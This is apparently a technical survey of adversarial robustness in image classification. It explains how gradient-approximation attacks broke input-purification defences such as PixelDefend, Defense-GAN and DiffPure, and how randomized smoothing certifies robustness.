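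The absence of warning signs doesn't prove that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a method that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%. The noise had hidden the gradient and made the network slightly less robust than it was without noise.

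### Two ways to recover the gradient

The first remedy is to approximate the purifier's gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Since g(x) ≈ x for a good purifier, the attacker can run the real purifier but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

gradient of L(f(g(x)), y) with respect to x ≈ gradient of L(f(u), y) with respect to u, at u = g(x)

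Against PixelDefend, one step of the attack works like this:

1. Run the real purifier on the current attacked picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified picture.
3. Use that gradient to adjust the attacked picture, as if the purifier weren't there.
4. Pull the result back inside the budget and repeat.

The attacker never has to differentiate through the 3,072 purification steps. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations than usual, but the errors mostly average out. The attacker still has to run the real purifier in step 1. Leaving it out there too would turn the procedure into an attack on the classifier alone, and Athalye and colleagues found that this kind of shortcut didn't work against PixelDefend.

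A purifier that barely changes clean pictures preserves clean accuracy, but making such small changes also makes its gradient easy for an attacker to approximate with BPDA. Drastic changes make the gradient harder to approximate but risk removing information the classifier needs.

The second remedy deals with randomness and is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If the purifier makes a random choice t, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all choices:

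gradient of E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[gradient of L(f(t(x)), y)]

The attacker runs the purifier several times, computes a gradient each time and averages the gradients. The resulting change to the input works for most random choices, so the attacker doesn't need to predict which one the defender will make.

One of the defences in the 2018 study resized each ImageNet picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers thought it computationally impossible to attack a large number of these random choices at once. Their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced this to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong in all ten trials.

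An attacker can combine the two remedies against a purifier that is both random and non-differentiable. Athalye and colleagues did this for the two more elaborate image transformations, and used BPDA alone for JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest transformation.

### What was left of the reported accuracy

Five of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients changed the input before classification. These are their results without any adversarial training:

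| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy found by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 92–99% | 55% |

PixelDefend's 9% accuracy is for a budget of about 8 levels and a classifier with 95% accuracy on clean pictures. Athalye and colleagues didn't attack exactly the system that Song and colleagues had built, because they used a newer version of PixelCNN that was available already trained. This difference is unlikely to explain the drop from 46% to 9%, since they also used a different attack, which took the purifier into account.

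They then put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network of the kind Mądry and colleagues introduced. The combination was no more robust than the network alone. Song and colleagues had reported a gain from combining the two methods because their attacks ignored the purifier and their network was trained only on one-step attacks.

The attack on PixelDefend also weakens the argument that classifiers err because adversarial pictures are improbable. The purifier replaced each attacked picture with one chosen to be more probable, and the classifier still got most of them wrong. However, greedy purification may not reach the highly probable pictures. The attack shows only that the whole system fails, so it can't distinguish errors caused by an imperfect purifier from errors that would remain with a perfect one.

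Thermometer encoding shows how obfuscated gradients can even weaken adversarial training. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter values. At ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The classifier has to learn this new format, so the encoding isn't purification in the strict sense. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, using an attack adapted to the encoding, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept without any encoding. The attack used in training was too weak for the network to learn to resist a stronger one.

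### Why a better Defense-GAN would have been easier to fool

Of the five defenses, only Defense-GAN kept more than half of its accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found that the idea behind it contributed little to this result.

They first looked for adversarial inputs among the pictures the generator can produce. They changed z rather than colour values, looking for a G(z) that was close to the original digit but that the classifier got wrong. This avoids the vanishing gradients because the attacker differentiates through the generator only once and never through Defense-GAN's search. The attack succeeded every time and took less than a minute per picture. The average L2 size of the change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier.

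A perfect version of Defense-GAN would replace each input with the closest picture the generator can produce. The adversarial pictures in this attack are already ones the generator can produce, so the defense would return them unchanged and the classifier would get them all wrong, for an accuracy of 0%.

The real Defense-GAN usually got the same pictures right, because errors in its search for z* made it more robust than the ideal version it approximates. The search doesn't find the closest match exactly, so Defense-GAN replaced the adversarial picture with a slightly different one. The attack was so precise that this was often enough to undo it.

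Athalye and colleagues attacked the real system with BPDA, which reduced its accuracy to 55%. The largest change among the successful attacks had an L2 length of about 4.0, nearly three times the average needed to fool an undefended classifier. The team left finding a better attack as an open problem.

An attacker can treat a defence that depends on random errors in its search much like one that adds random noise on purpose. A 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) does this. Like the first attack, its attack looks for a generated picture near the original, but at each step it also adds 100 different random shifts of a fixed length to the generated picture and tries to make the classifier err on average over all of them. The resulting picture is surrounded by others that the classifier also gets wrong, so the label will probably still be wrong wherever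 Defense-GAN's search ends up nearby.

With the same limit of about 4.0, this attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy from 55% to 3%. Both figures are for the settings used by Athalye and colleagues, who had given the search 20,000 steps instead of the original 200. Samangouei and colleagues had warned that too many steps would let the generator reproduce the attack, so the tested version may have been weaker than the published defence. Jalal and colleagues also attacked the original version with 200 steps. Its reconstructions varied much more from one run to the next, so they had to use larger shifts, of length 1 to 3.5 instead of 0.5, but accuracy still fell to 5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* accordingly treats Defense-GAN as broken.

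A change of length 4.0 is large for MNIST, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for adversarially trained networks. The attack on perfect projection, which succeeded on every digit with an average change of 2.1, allows a rough comparison. In tests by Jalal and colleagues, a network trained with PGD kept about 76% accuracy against changes of up to 2.5. The networks and attacks differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that even a perfect Defense-GAN would be much less robust than a network with ordinary adversarial training.

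### Using the generator for training instead

Jalal and colleagues didn't conclude that the generator was useless. They used it to find adversarial inputs for training. Their method looks for pairs of generated pictures that are nearly identical but that the classifier treats very differently, and then trains the classifier to treat them alike. These pairs needn't resemble any particular training picture, so they can expose errors that an attack on the training set would miss. The group alternated this with ordinary PGD training on MNIST:

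| Training method | Accuracy, changes up to 1.5 | Accuracy, changes up to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| TRADES | 91.9% | 69.6% |
| PGD training plus generated pairs | 96.3% | 95.2% |

All three networks were trained with a budget of 1.5, and the attack was 40-step PGD. The improvement in the first column is plausible. The second column is harder to believe, because the new network lost only about one point when the attacker's budget rose by two thirds, while the other two lost 14 and 22 points. An attack that hardly benefits from a larger budget is one of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Increasing PGD to 100 steps made almost no difference, but that is still the same kind of attack, so a black-box attack such as Square Attack would be a better check.

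## How well does purification with diffusion models hold?

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier purifiers to their generative models. GANs tend to leave out parts of the clean distribution, and other models generated poor images or lacked useful randomness. Diffusion models generate better and more varied images, and they are trained to remove noise, which is similar to purification.

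On CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the purifier DiffPure had higher robust accuracy than every adversarially trained network it was compared with. It no longer has that lead under the stronger attacks developed since.

### Adding noise, then removing it

DiffPure adds random noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's small changes but leave the object recognisable. The model, trained only on clean pictures, fills in the lost detail.

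Diffusion time t runs from 0, the original picture, to 1, which is almost pure noise. The defender chooses a time t* and mixes the input x′ with noise:

x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is a separate draw from the standard normal distribution for each colour value. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* increases, so a larger t* means a fainter picture and more noise.

The second step runs the process backwards from t* to 0. A neural network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of noisy pictures and points towards more probable ones. Each backward step moves the picture in the direction of the score and adds a little fresh noise. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 and steps of 0.001, so cleaning one picture takes 100 passes through the network. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned picture.

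Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the object. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, measured this trade-off on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, using an attack of their own:

| t* | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71.9% | 12.5% |
| 0.10 | 68.8% | 24.6% |
| 0.15 | 67.8% | 28.1% |
| 0.20 | 65.6% | 26.8% |

### What the two theorems prove

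The first theorem uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero only if they are identical. Let p_t be the distribution of clean pictures after adding noise up to time t, and q_t the same for adversarial pictures. Nie and colleagues prove that

d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = −½ β(t) · F(p_t, q_t) ≤ 0

β(t) is the rate at which the process adds noise. F is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions. Neither can be negative, so adding noise always brings the distributions closer together until they are equal.

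The theorem supports the idea behind DiffPure, but it doesn't show how close the distributions are at any particular t*. It also holds for almost any two distributions, so noise makes photographs of cats and lorries harder to tell apart too. DiffPure works only if the attack disappears before the class does, which the theorem doesn't establish.

Even identical distributions wouldn't guarantee correct labels. If half of all pictures showed cats and half showed dogs, an attack could make the purifier turn every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat. That could make every label wrong without changing the distribution.

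The second theorem limits how far the purified picture x̂ can be from the clean picture x. With a chosen probability, such as 95%,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · S

δ is the attacker's change, and γ is half the total of β(t) up to t*. C depends on the number of colour values and the chosen probability, and S comes from an assumed limit on the size of the estimated score. The last two terms grow with t*, which is why Nie and colleagues conclude that t* has to stay small.

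The first term, however, is the full length of the attack for every t*. The bound is therefore lowest at t* = 0, when the purifier does nothing. It limits how much purification can damage a picture, but it can't show that purification removes any of the attack.

### How close do the distributions get?

The size of the noise depends on the schedule for β. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), the noise added per step rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, which means β rises from 0.1 to 20 in continuous time. At t* = 0.1 this gives α ≈ 0.896, so DiffPure multiplies the picture by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 to every colour value.

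Diffusion models usually rescale colour values to between −1 and 1. On that scale, a change of 8 levels is about 0.063, or 0.059 after the picture is dimmed. The noise on each value is more than five times as large, so it seems to mask the attack.

But the attacker changes 3,072 values together. If each changes by the full budget, the total change has an L2 length of 0.059 × √3,072, or about 3.3. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 in every direction, so the attack shifts the noisy picture by about 10 standard deviations in the attack's direction. Someone who knew both the clean picture and the attack could tell from the noisy picture whether the attack was present, with an error rate of about one in six million. If the colour values ran from 0 to 1 instead, the shift would still be about 5 standard deviations.

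Adding noise reduces the KL divergence for this pair of pictures from infinity, because the originals were different, to about 52 nats. The theorem requires this decrease, but the pair is still almost perfectly distinguishable. Kang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the total variation distance for such a pair. With these settings their bound is 1.41, which is uninformative because total variation distance can never exceed 1.

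The purifier has a harder task than this observer because it knows neither the clean picture nor the attack. Clean pictures also often differ from one another by more than the attack changes them, so the distributions of clean and attacked pictures could be much closer than a single clean picture and its attacked version. For the distributions, the calculation for pairs gives an upper limit of about 52 nats but no useful lower limit. The theorem is therefore consistent with the noise hiding the attack completely or leaving it almost intact.

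More noise would hide even a known attack, but it would also hide more of the picture. Reducing the shift to one standard deviation would take a t* of about 0.5. The picture would then have 28% of its original contrast, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96, which would leave little of most small photographs.

### The original evaluation

To compute the exact gradient of DiffPure, an attacker has to trace it back through all 100 denoising steps. Standard backpropagation stores every intermediate result, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs an amount of memory that doesn't grow with the number of steps.

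The DiffPure paper averaged gradients over 20 random runs of the purifier and reported the lower accuracy from two versions of AutoAttack. Because this was slow, the paper tested only 512 images. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network with the same design and no extra data had 65.2% robust accuracy on the same images. With 512 images, chance can move these robust accuracies by about 4 points either way. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, one classifier reached 40.9% robust accuracy with DiffPure, and the best adversarially trained network of that type reached 37.9%.

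The group also looked for signs of obfuscated gradients. The black-box Square Attack left accuracy at 85.4%, so the white-box attack did more damage, as expected when gradients aren't obfuscated. This showed that the adjoint gradients were useful to an attacker, but not that they were accurate enough to find most of the errors.

### Better gradients within the same budget

The adjoint method gives an exact gradient only if the solver is exact, but in practice solvers take steps of finite size and make small errors. Lee and Kim instead used a surrogate that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. If the chain of steps is short enough to fit in memory, ordinary software can compute the surrogate's exact gradient, although the surrogate differs slightly from the original purifier.

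PGD with averaged gradients was much more effective with the surrogate than with the adjoint method, reducing DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.8% rather than 74.4%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 63.6%, about 17 points higher than under PGD with the surrogate, so AutoAttack can greatly overstate a diffusion purifier's robustness.

Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. GDMP, which also uses a diffusion model, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under the surrogate attack. DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.2% to 0%. Adding the SODEF defence to an existing classifier lowered its accuracy under attack from 53.7% to 49.3% when the attacker computed gradients directly. With adjoint gradients, SODEF had appeared to raise accuracy to 57.8%.

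Kang and colleagues solved the memory problem differently. Their attack stores only the intermediate pictures and recomputes the steps one at a time, working backwards. For a batch of 16 pictures, the ordinary method needed about 39 gigabytes of memory for 20 diffusion steps. Their method needed about 4 gigabytes for 1,000 steps, although each gradient took 86 seconds at that length.

DiffAttack also changes what the attacker maximises. It adds a term to the classifier's loss that grows as the partly denoised pictures move away from the noisy pictures at the same stage of the forward process. This gives the attacker a signal at many points along the chain, instead of only one at the end that must be passed back through every step. With this attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 46.9%.

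*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) also recomputes each step, but uses the exact gradient of the ordinary loss. Its tests used 510 CIFAR-10 pictures and 100 attack steps. DiffPure kept 42.8% accuracy under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, and 41.8% under ordinary PGD.

The table compares the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, using the PGD figures for Lee and Kim and for Du and colleagues:

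| Evaluation | How the attacker gets the gradient | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 70.6% | 78.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter surrogate | 46.8% | 79.5% |
| Kang and colleagues | Recomputed steps, extra loss | 46.9% | 64.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Recomputed steps, exact | 41.8% | 77.7% |

In the L-infinity column, DiffPure scores below 50% in all three re-evaluations. These scores are close to the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network and nearly 30 points below those of the best adversarially trained networks.

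DiffPure does better in the L2 column, where two of the three re-evaluations found almost no drop. Their figures are close to the 78.8% that RobustBench lists for an adversarially trained network Nie and colleagues used for comparison, which has the same design and was trained without extra data. Only DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's L2 accuracy substantially, and there is reason to doubt how it counted successful attacks.

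### When has an attack on a random system succeeded?

DiffPure can give the same picture different labels on different runs. Suppose it labels an altered picture correctly 90% of the time. An attacker who checks the label once after each of 100 steps, and stops at the first error, is almost certain to record a success. But the altered picture would usually get the right label if someone submitted it again.

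Du and colleagues therefore separate the attack from the test. They save the altered pictures, run each through the purifier 50 times, and average the classifier's outputs. On pictures from DiffAttack, this gave DiffPure an accuracy of 61.6%, compared with the 46.9% Kang and colleagues reported. With a single fresh run per picture, accuracy was 55.5%. For Du and colleagues' own APGD attack, accuracy was 42.8% with averaging and 45.7% with a single run.

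The close agreement between 46.8% and 46.9% in the table therefore looks partly coincidental. Du and colleagues were comparing a rival attack with their own, so an independent rerun would be useful. But their own attack passes the stricter test, and the conclusion that DiffPure's L-infinity accuracy is below 50% doesn't depend on DiffAttack. Counting lucky runs could also explain DiffAttack's unusually low L2 figure.

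A single run per picture also gives a noisy measurement. In three repeats on the same 60 pictures, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one run per picture and from 55% to 58% with 50 runs.

The results on ImageNet are similar but less precise. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.9% for one classifier. Kang and colleagues found 28.1% for the same classifier, and Du and colleagues found 22%, though the 22% figure comes from only 100 images.

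Du and colleagues also tested a purifier based on an energy-based model, which assigns lower numbers to more probable pictures. The purifier changes each picture in 1,500 small, noisy steps towards lower numbers. Earlier researchers had reported 54.9% accuracy for this kind of purifier under BPDA, but Du and colleagues found 6.1% when the attack used exact gradients. They had retrained the model with a smoother internal function to get usable gradients, so the two systems weren't identical. However, the retrained version still had 49.8% accuracy under BPDA, which suggests that the better gradient caused most of the drop.

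BPDA broke PixelDefend, but DiffPure kept 86.1% accuracy under the same attack in Du and colleagues' tests, probably because DiffPure redraws much of the fine detail in a picture. BPDA treats the purifier as if it did nothing, so it gives the attacker no information about which changes will survive. Researchers who relied on BPDA as the strongest available attack therefore overestimated the robustness of purifiers like DiffPure.

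### Changes that look like part of the picture

These re-evaluations used the same budgets as the original evaluation and improved only the search. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) also introduced a different kind of change to the input. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) describes it as an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and uses a measure of perceptual similarity to keep the result close to the original input.

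Smooth changes could be hard to remove because they resemble variations found in clean photographs. Suppose one attacker brightens an 8 by 8 patch of a picture by 8 levels, while another brightens and darkens alternate pixels in the same patch by 8 levels, like a chessboard. Both changes have the same length, and the noise hides them equally well. But clean photographs contain many slightly brighter patches and few faint chessboards, so the model will probably keep the first change and smooth away the second when it denoises the picture.

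Wesego and Rooshenas tested the low-frequency attack against a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model, using 64 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 0% in all three trials. A simpler purifier that removes the noise in a single step also scored 0%.

This figure can't be compared directly with the 42%, which describes changes of at most 8 levels, because DiffBreak's smooth changes follow a different limit. An adversarially trained network might also do badly against them, but Wesego and Rooshenas's comparison doesn't include one. The result does show that DiffPure's accuracy against norm-bounded changes doesn't reliably predict its accuracy against other changes that people might overlook, although Nie and colleagues had presented DiffPure as a defence against unseen attacks.

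### A reply from the defenders

Wesego and Rooshenas ran that test as part of the case for their own purifier, TARO. Instead of adding noise once and removing it, TARO adjusts the picture over many rounds. In each round it adds a little noise to one copy and more noise to another, then denoises both. The first result keeps more of the picture's detail, including some of the attack. The second loses more of both. TARO moves the picture towards a target that combines them:

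target = coarse + k · (fine − coarse)

The "coarse" result comes from the noisier copy and the "fine" result from the other. The target is the coarse result at k = 0 and the fine result at k = 1. The best setting against L-infinity attacks was k = 1.5, which goes beyond the fine result. Clean accuracy in that test was 93.1% at k = 1.5 and 82.3% at k = 0.5.

Wesego and Rooshenas report 88.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.5% clean accuracy. That would be about 15 points above the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench. But their attack took only 20 steps and used an approximate gradient that covered one step of the purification. They warn that incomplete gradients can greatly exaggerate the robustness of purifiers like theirs.

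TARO's L2 results also suggest that the L-infinity attack was too weak. The version of TARO that combines two noise levels kept 88.3% accuracy under the L-infinity attack but only 69.2% under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5. The L-infinity attack can change every colour value by 8 levels, while the L2 attack can change them by only about 2 on average, so the L-infinity attack could make most of the same changes. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because an L2 attack can change a few values by more than 8 levels, but it's surprising that the attack with more room to change the image did so much less damage. Against DiffPure, the L-infinity attack does more damage than the L2 attack.

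A stricter test supports this suspicion. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the whole purification process, the same version of TARO had an accuracy of 71.1%, about 17 points lower. They used 128 pictures, so the margin of error is about 8 points. Lee and Kim had found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD against DiffPure, so the true figure could be lower. If it held at around 71%, TARO would nearly match the best adversarially trained networks without any training on adversarial inputs, but so far only its designers have tested it.

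Another version kept 87.5% under the stricter attack and 90.1% under DiffBreak's. It adds a component, trained on generated adversarial inputs, that estimates how likely a given change is to be an attack. Its results therefore can't show that robustness is possible without training on such inputs. Plain TARO wasn't part of the DiffBreak comparison.

### Why does purification help at all?

The purifier removes almost all of the effect of attacks aimed only at the classifier. When Nie and colleagues put DiffPure in front of a classifier that such attacks had reduced to 0% accuracy, its accuracy on the same altered pictures rose to 89.6%, about the same as on clean pictures. But a white-box attacker, who looks for changes that survive purification, finds them for more than half of the pictures.

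Randomness could also protect the system, because an attacker can't predict what the purifier will do. Nie and colleagues tested this by replacing the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, keeping only the noise added at the start. Robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, which they took as evidence that randomness matters.

The later results make this comparison much less convincing. When the attack uses better gradients, the random version keeps only about 42% to 47% accuracy, not far above the deterministic version's 39.9%. Much of the original difference may have come from the adjoint attack working badly on the random version. The deterministic version might also lose accuracy under a better attack, so it is unclear how much randomness helps, if at all.

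Other results suggest that unpredictability contributes little to robustness. Averaging 50 runs makes DiffPure's answers almost deterministic, but in the APGD test it lowered robust accuracy by only 3 points. It also raised clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3%. The energy-based purifier adds noise at each of its 1,500 steps, yet its robust accuracy still fell to 6.1%. Nie and colleagues tried a similar noisy search with DiffPure's own diffusion model, and its robust accuracy was only 38.5% even under the adjoint attack.

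Adding noise can also help by smoothing the classifier. When noise is added to two similar pictures, many of the resulting noisy pictures could have come from either one. The system treats each noisy picture the same way whichever original it came from, so its average answer can't change too abruptly between the two originals. Certified defences based on noise use the same principle.

Smoothing helps most when the attack is small compared with the noise. An L2 change of 0.5 shifts the noisy picture by about 4 standard deviations at the t* that Nie and colleagues chose for that budget, compared with 10 for a full L-infinity change. Consistent with this, DiffPure kept 77.7% accuracy under the L2 attack in Du and colleagues' PGD tests and 41.8% under the L-infinity attack, a gap of 36 points. For adversarially trained networks of the same design, the gap on RobustBench is about 18 points (78.8%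 and 60.8%).

But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because at 4 standard deviations the two clouds share only about 5% of their probability, and at 10 they share practically none. The denoiser must also help, probably by erasing changes that don't look like parts of a photograph, which leaves the attacker with fewer useful ones. An attacker who can change each colour value by at most 8 levels can't always find a change that both survives the denoiser and alters the label. DiffBreak's smooth changes, which don't have to meet that limit, succeeded on every picture tested.

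## Can a model be robust without training on adversarial inputs?

A purifier g followed by a classifier f is itself a classifier. It withstands every attack on a picture x with true label y if and only if

f(g(x′)) = y for every x′ within the budget ε of x

So g has to map every such x′ to a picture that f labels correctly, but that picture needn't look like x. Someone who already has a robust classifier h could build a purifier g that runs h on the input and returns a stored photograph of the class h chose. If f labels the stored photographs correctly, f(g(x′)) always equals h(x′), so an ordinary f with this purifier is exactly as robust as h.

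Nobody would use this purifier, since h could classify the inputs alone, but it shows that a purifier good enough to protect f exists whenever a robust classifier exists. The converse also holds, because a successful purifier followed by f is itself a robust classifier. Purification therefore can't avoid the difficulty of classifying under attack.

Robustness depends only on which label the whole system gives to each input, so two systems that agree on every input are equally robust, even if only one was trained on adversarial inputs. Such training therefore can't be logically necessary. It could still be the only way anyone knows to find a robust system, and refuting that would require an actual robust classifier trained without adversarial inputs.

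### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing produces such classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier S by a vote:

S(x) = the label that f gives most often to x + z

Here z is random noise, drawn separately for each colour value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Two earlier groups had proved weaker guarantees for the same operation.

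An ordinary network does badly as f, because pictures with a useful amount of noise are unlike anything in its training data. With σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 length of about 28. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on pictures with random noise of the same size. They drew the noise without regard to what f gets wrong, so the training used no adversarial inputs.

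Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no change with an L2 length below R can alter the vote:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

To see why this holds, suppose there are only two labels and f is right on 99% of the noisy copies of a clean picture. An attacker who shifts the picture by δ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. This does the most damage if all of f's errors lie in the direction of the shift, beyond a flat boundary. Since 1% of the cloud lies beyond that boundary, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the clean picture.

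If the attacker moves the picture by 1.0, it is still 0.16 short of the boundary, and f labels about 63% of the noisy copies correctly, so the vote still gives the right answer. A move of 1.16 would tie the vote. Any other arrangement of the errors would help the attacker less, so the guarantee holds for every f with these probabilities. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula can't be improved without more information about f, because for any larger change the vote would fail for some f with the same probabilities.

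The guarantee is much weaker in the L-infinity norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 5 levels each gives an L2 length of 1.16, so the certificate covers an L-infinity budget of only about 5/255. Covering 8/255 with the same noise would require f to misclassify no more than about one noisy copy in 4,000. On a 224 by 224 colour picture, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of less than one level per value. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions negative results about smoothing and attempts to certify regions of other shapes.

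### Certified accuracy and what it costs

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly with a certificate of at least r. These are Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with the best σ for each radius:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
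| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

Guessing would give 0.1% accuracy, so the first row is enough to show that a model can be usefully robust without training on adversarial inputs. However, the table covers only small changes. With an L2 length of 1.0, an attacker can alter 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 picture by 8 levels each. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value allows an L2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

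Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They have the network label 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely label, then 100,000 more to find a lower limit on pA. They assign all the remaining probability to the second most likely label. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On one graphics card, certifying an image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

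The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if f gives every copy the same label, a finite sample can't show that pA is exactly 1. With 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is:

| Noisy copies | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |

A defender who only wants a label can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The procedure declines to answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly shorter than R, which can make the vote so close that the system often gives no answer, even though it can't make the wrong label win.

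### A purifier with a proof

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can itself be a denoiser followed by a classifier. Salman and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as a way to protect a classifier that somebody else had already trained. In 2022, Carlini and a different group of colleagues used an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to the input.
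2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model.
3. Label the result with an ordinary classifier.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most common label.

For step 2, the defender picks the diffusion time that corresponds to this much noise. In DiffPure's mixing formula, this is the time at which √((1 − α)/α) equals σ, with σ measured on the model's colour scale. Neither network needs training on adversarial inputs or any other training for this purpose.

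DiffPure performs the first three steps in much the same way, so taking a vote over enough runs would give it a certificate too. But the noise it adds is small compared with a full L-infinity attack. Certifying a budget of 8/255 at DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting would require the classifier to mislabel fewer than one in 10²³ purified copies.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) point out in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* that the label Salman and colleagues' method certifies may be wrong, and that the certified radius may be smaller than the defender wants. Even a classifier that makes very few errors on clean pictures may have low certified accuracy once the defender adds the noise and the denoiser.

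The method also takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) follows Carlini's group in using a denoiser with 552 million weights and a classifier with 305 million, and it labels 10,000 noisy copies of an image for each certificate. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser has 50 million weights and the classifier has 87 million.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* tries to fix a different problem, that no single noise level suits every radius. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, σ = 0.25 was best at a radius of 0.5 and σ = 1 at a radius of 3, but clean accuracy was 23 points lower at σ = 1. The new method chooses the noise level separately for each input. The paper reports strong certified accuracy at both small and large radii, with a modest increase in computation. The original proof assumes the same σ for the clean and perturbed inputs, so the certificate would no longer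 hold if an attacker could change which σ the system picks.

More elaborate denoising has had mixed results. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) compared several methods on 250 ImageNet pictures, with σ between 1 and 2. For two of them, replacing a single denoising run with a vote over five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Voting makes the classifier choose its most likely label even more often. With two labels, a majority of five is right 94% of the time if single runs are right 80% of the time, but only 16% of the time if single runs are right 30% of the time. Easy pictures therefore get larger certificates, and the system gets difficult ones wrong more often.

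### Adversarial inputs still raise certified accuracy

Certified defences can be trained without adversarial inputs, but they often work better with them. In 2019, before their paper on denoising, Salman and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifier and trained f on the resulting adversarial inputs. The attack has to raise the average loss over many noisy copies of an input, because a change that fools f on one copy may not affect the vote. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* credits this combination of smoothing and adversarial training with the best certified L2 radii of its time.

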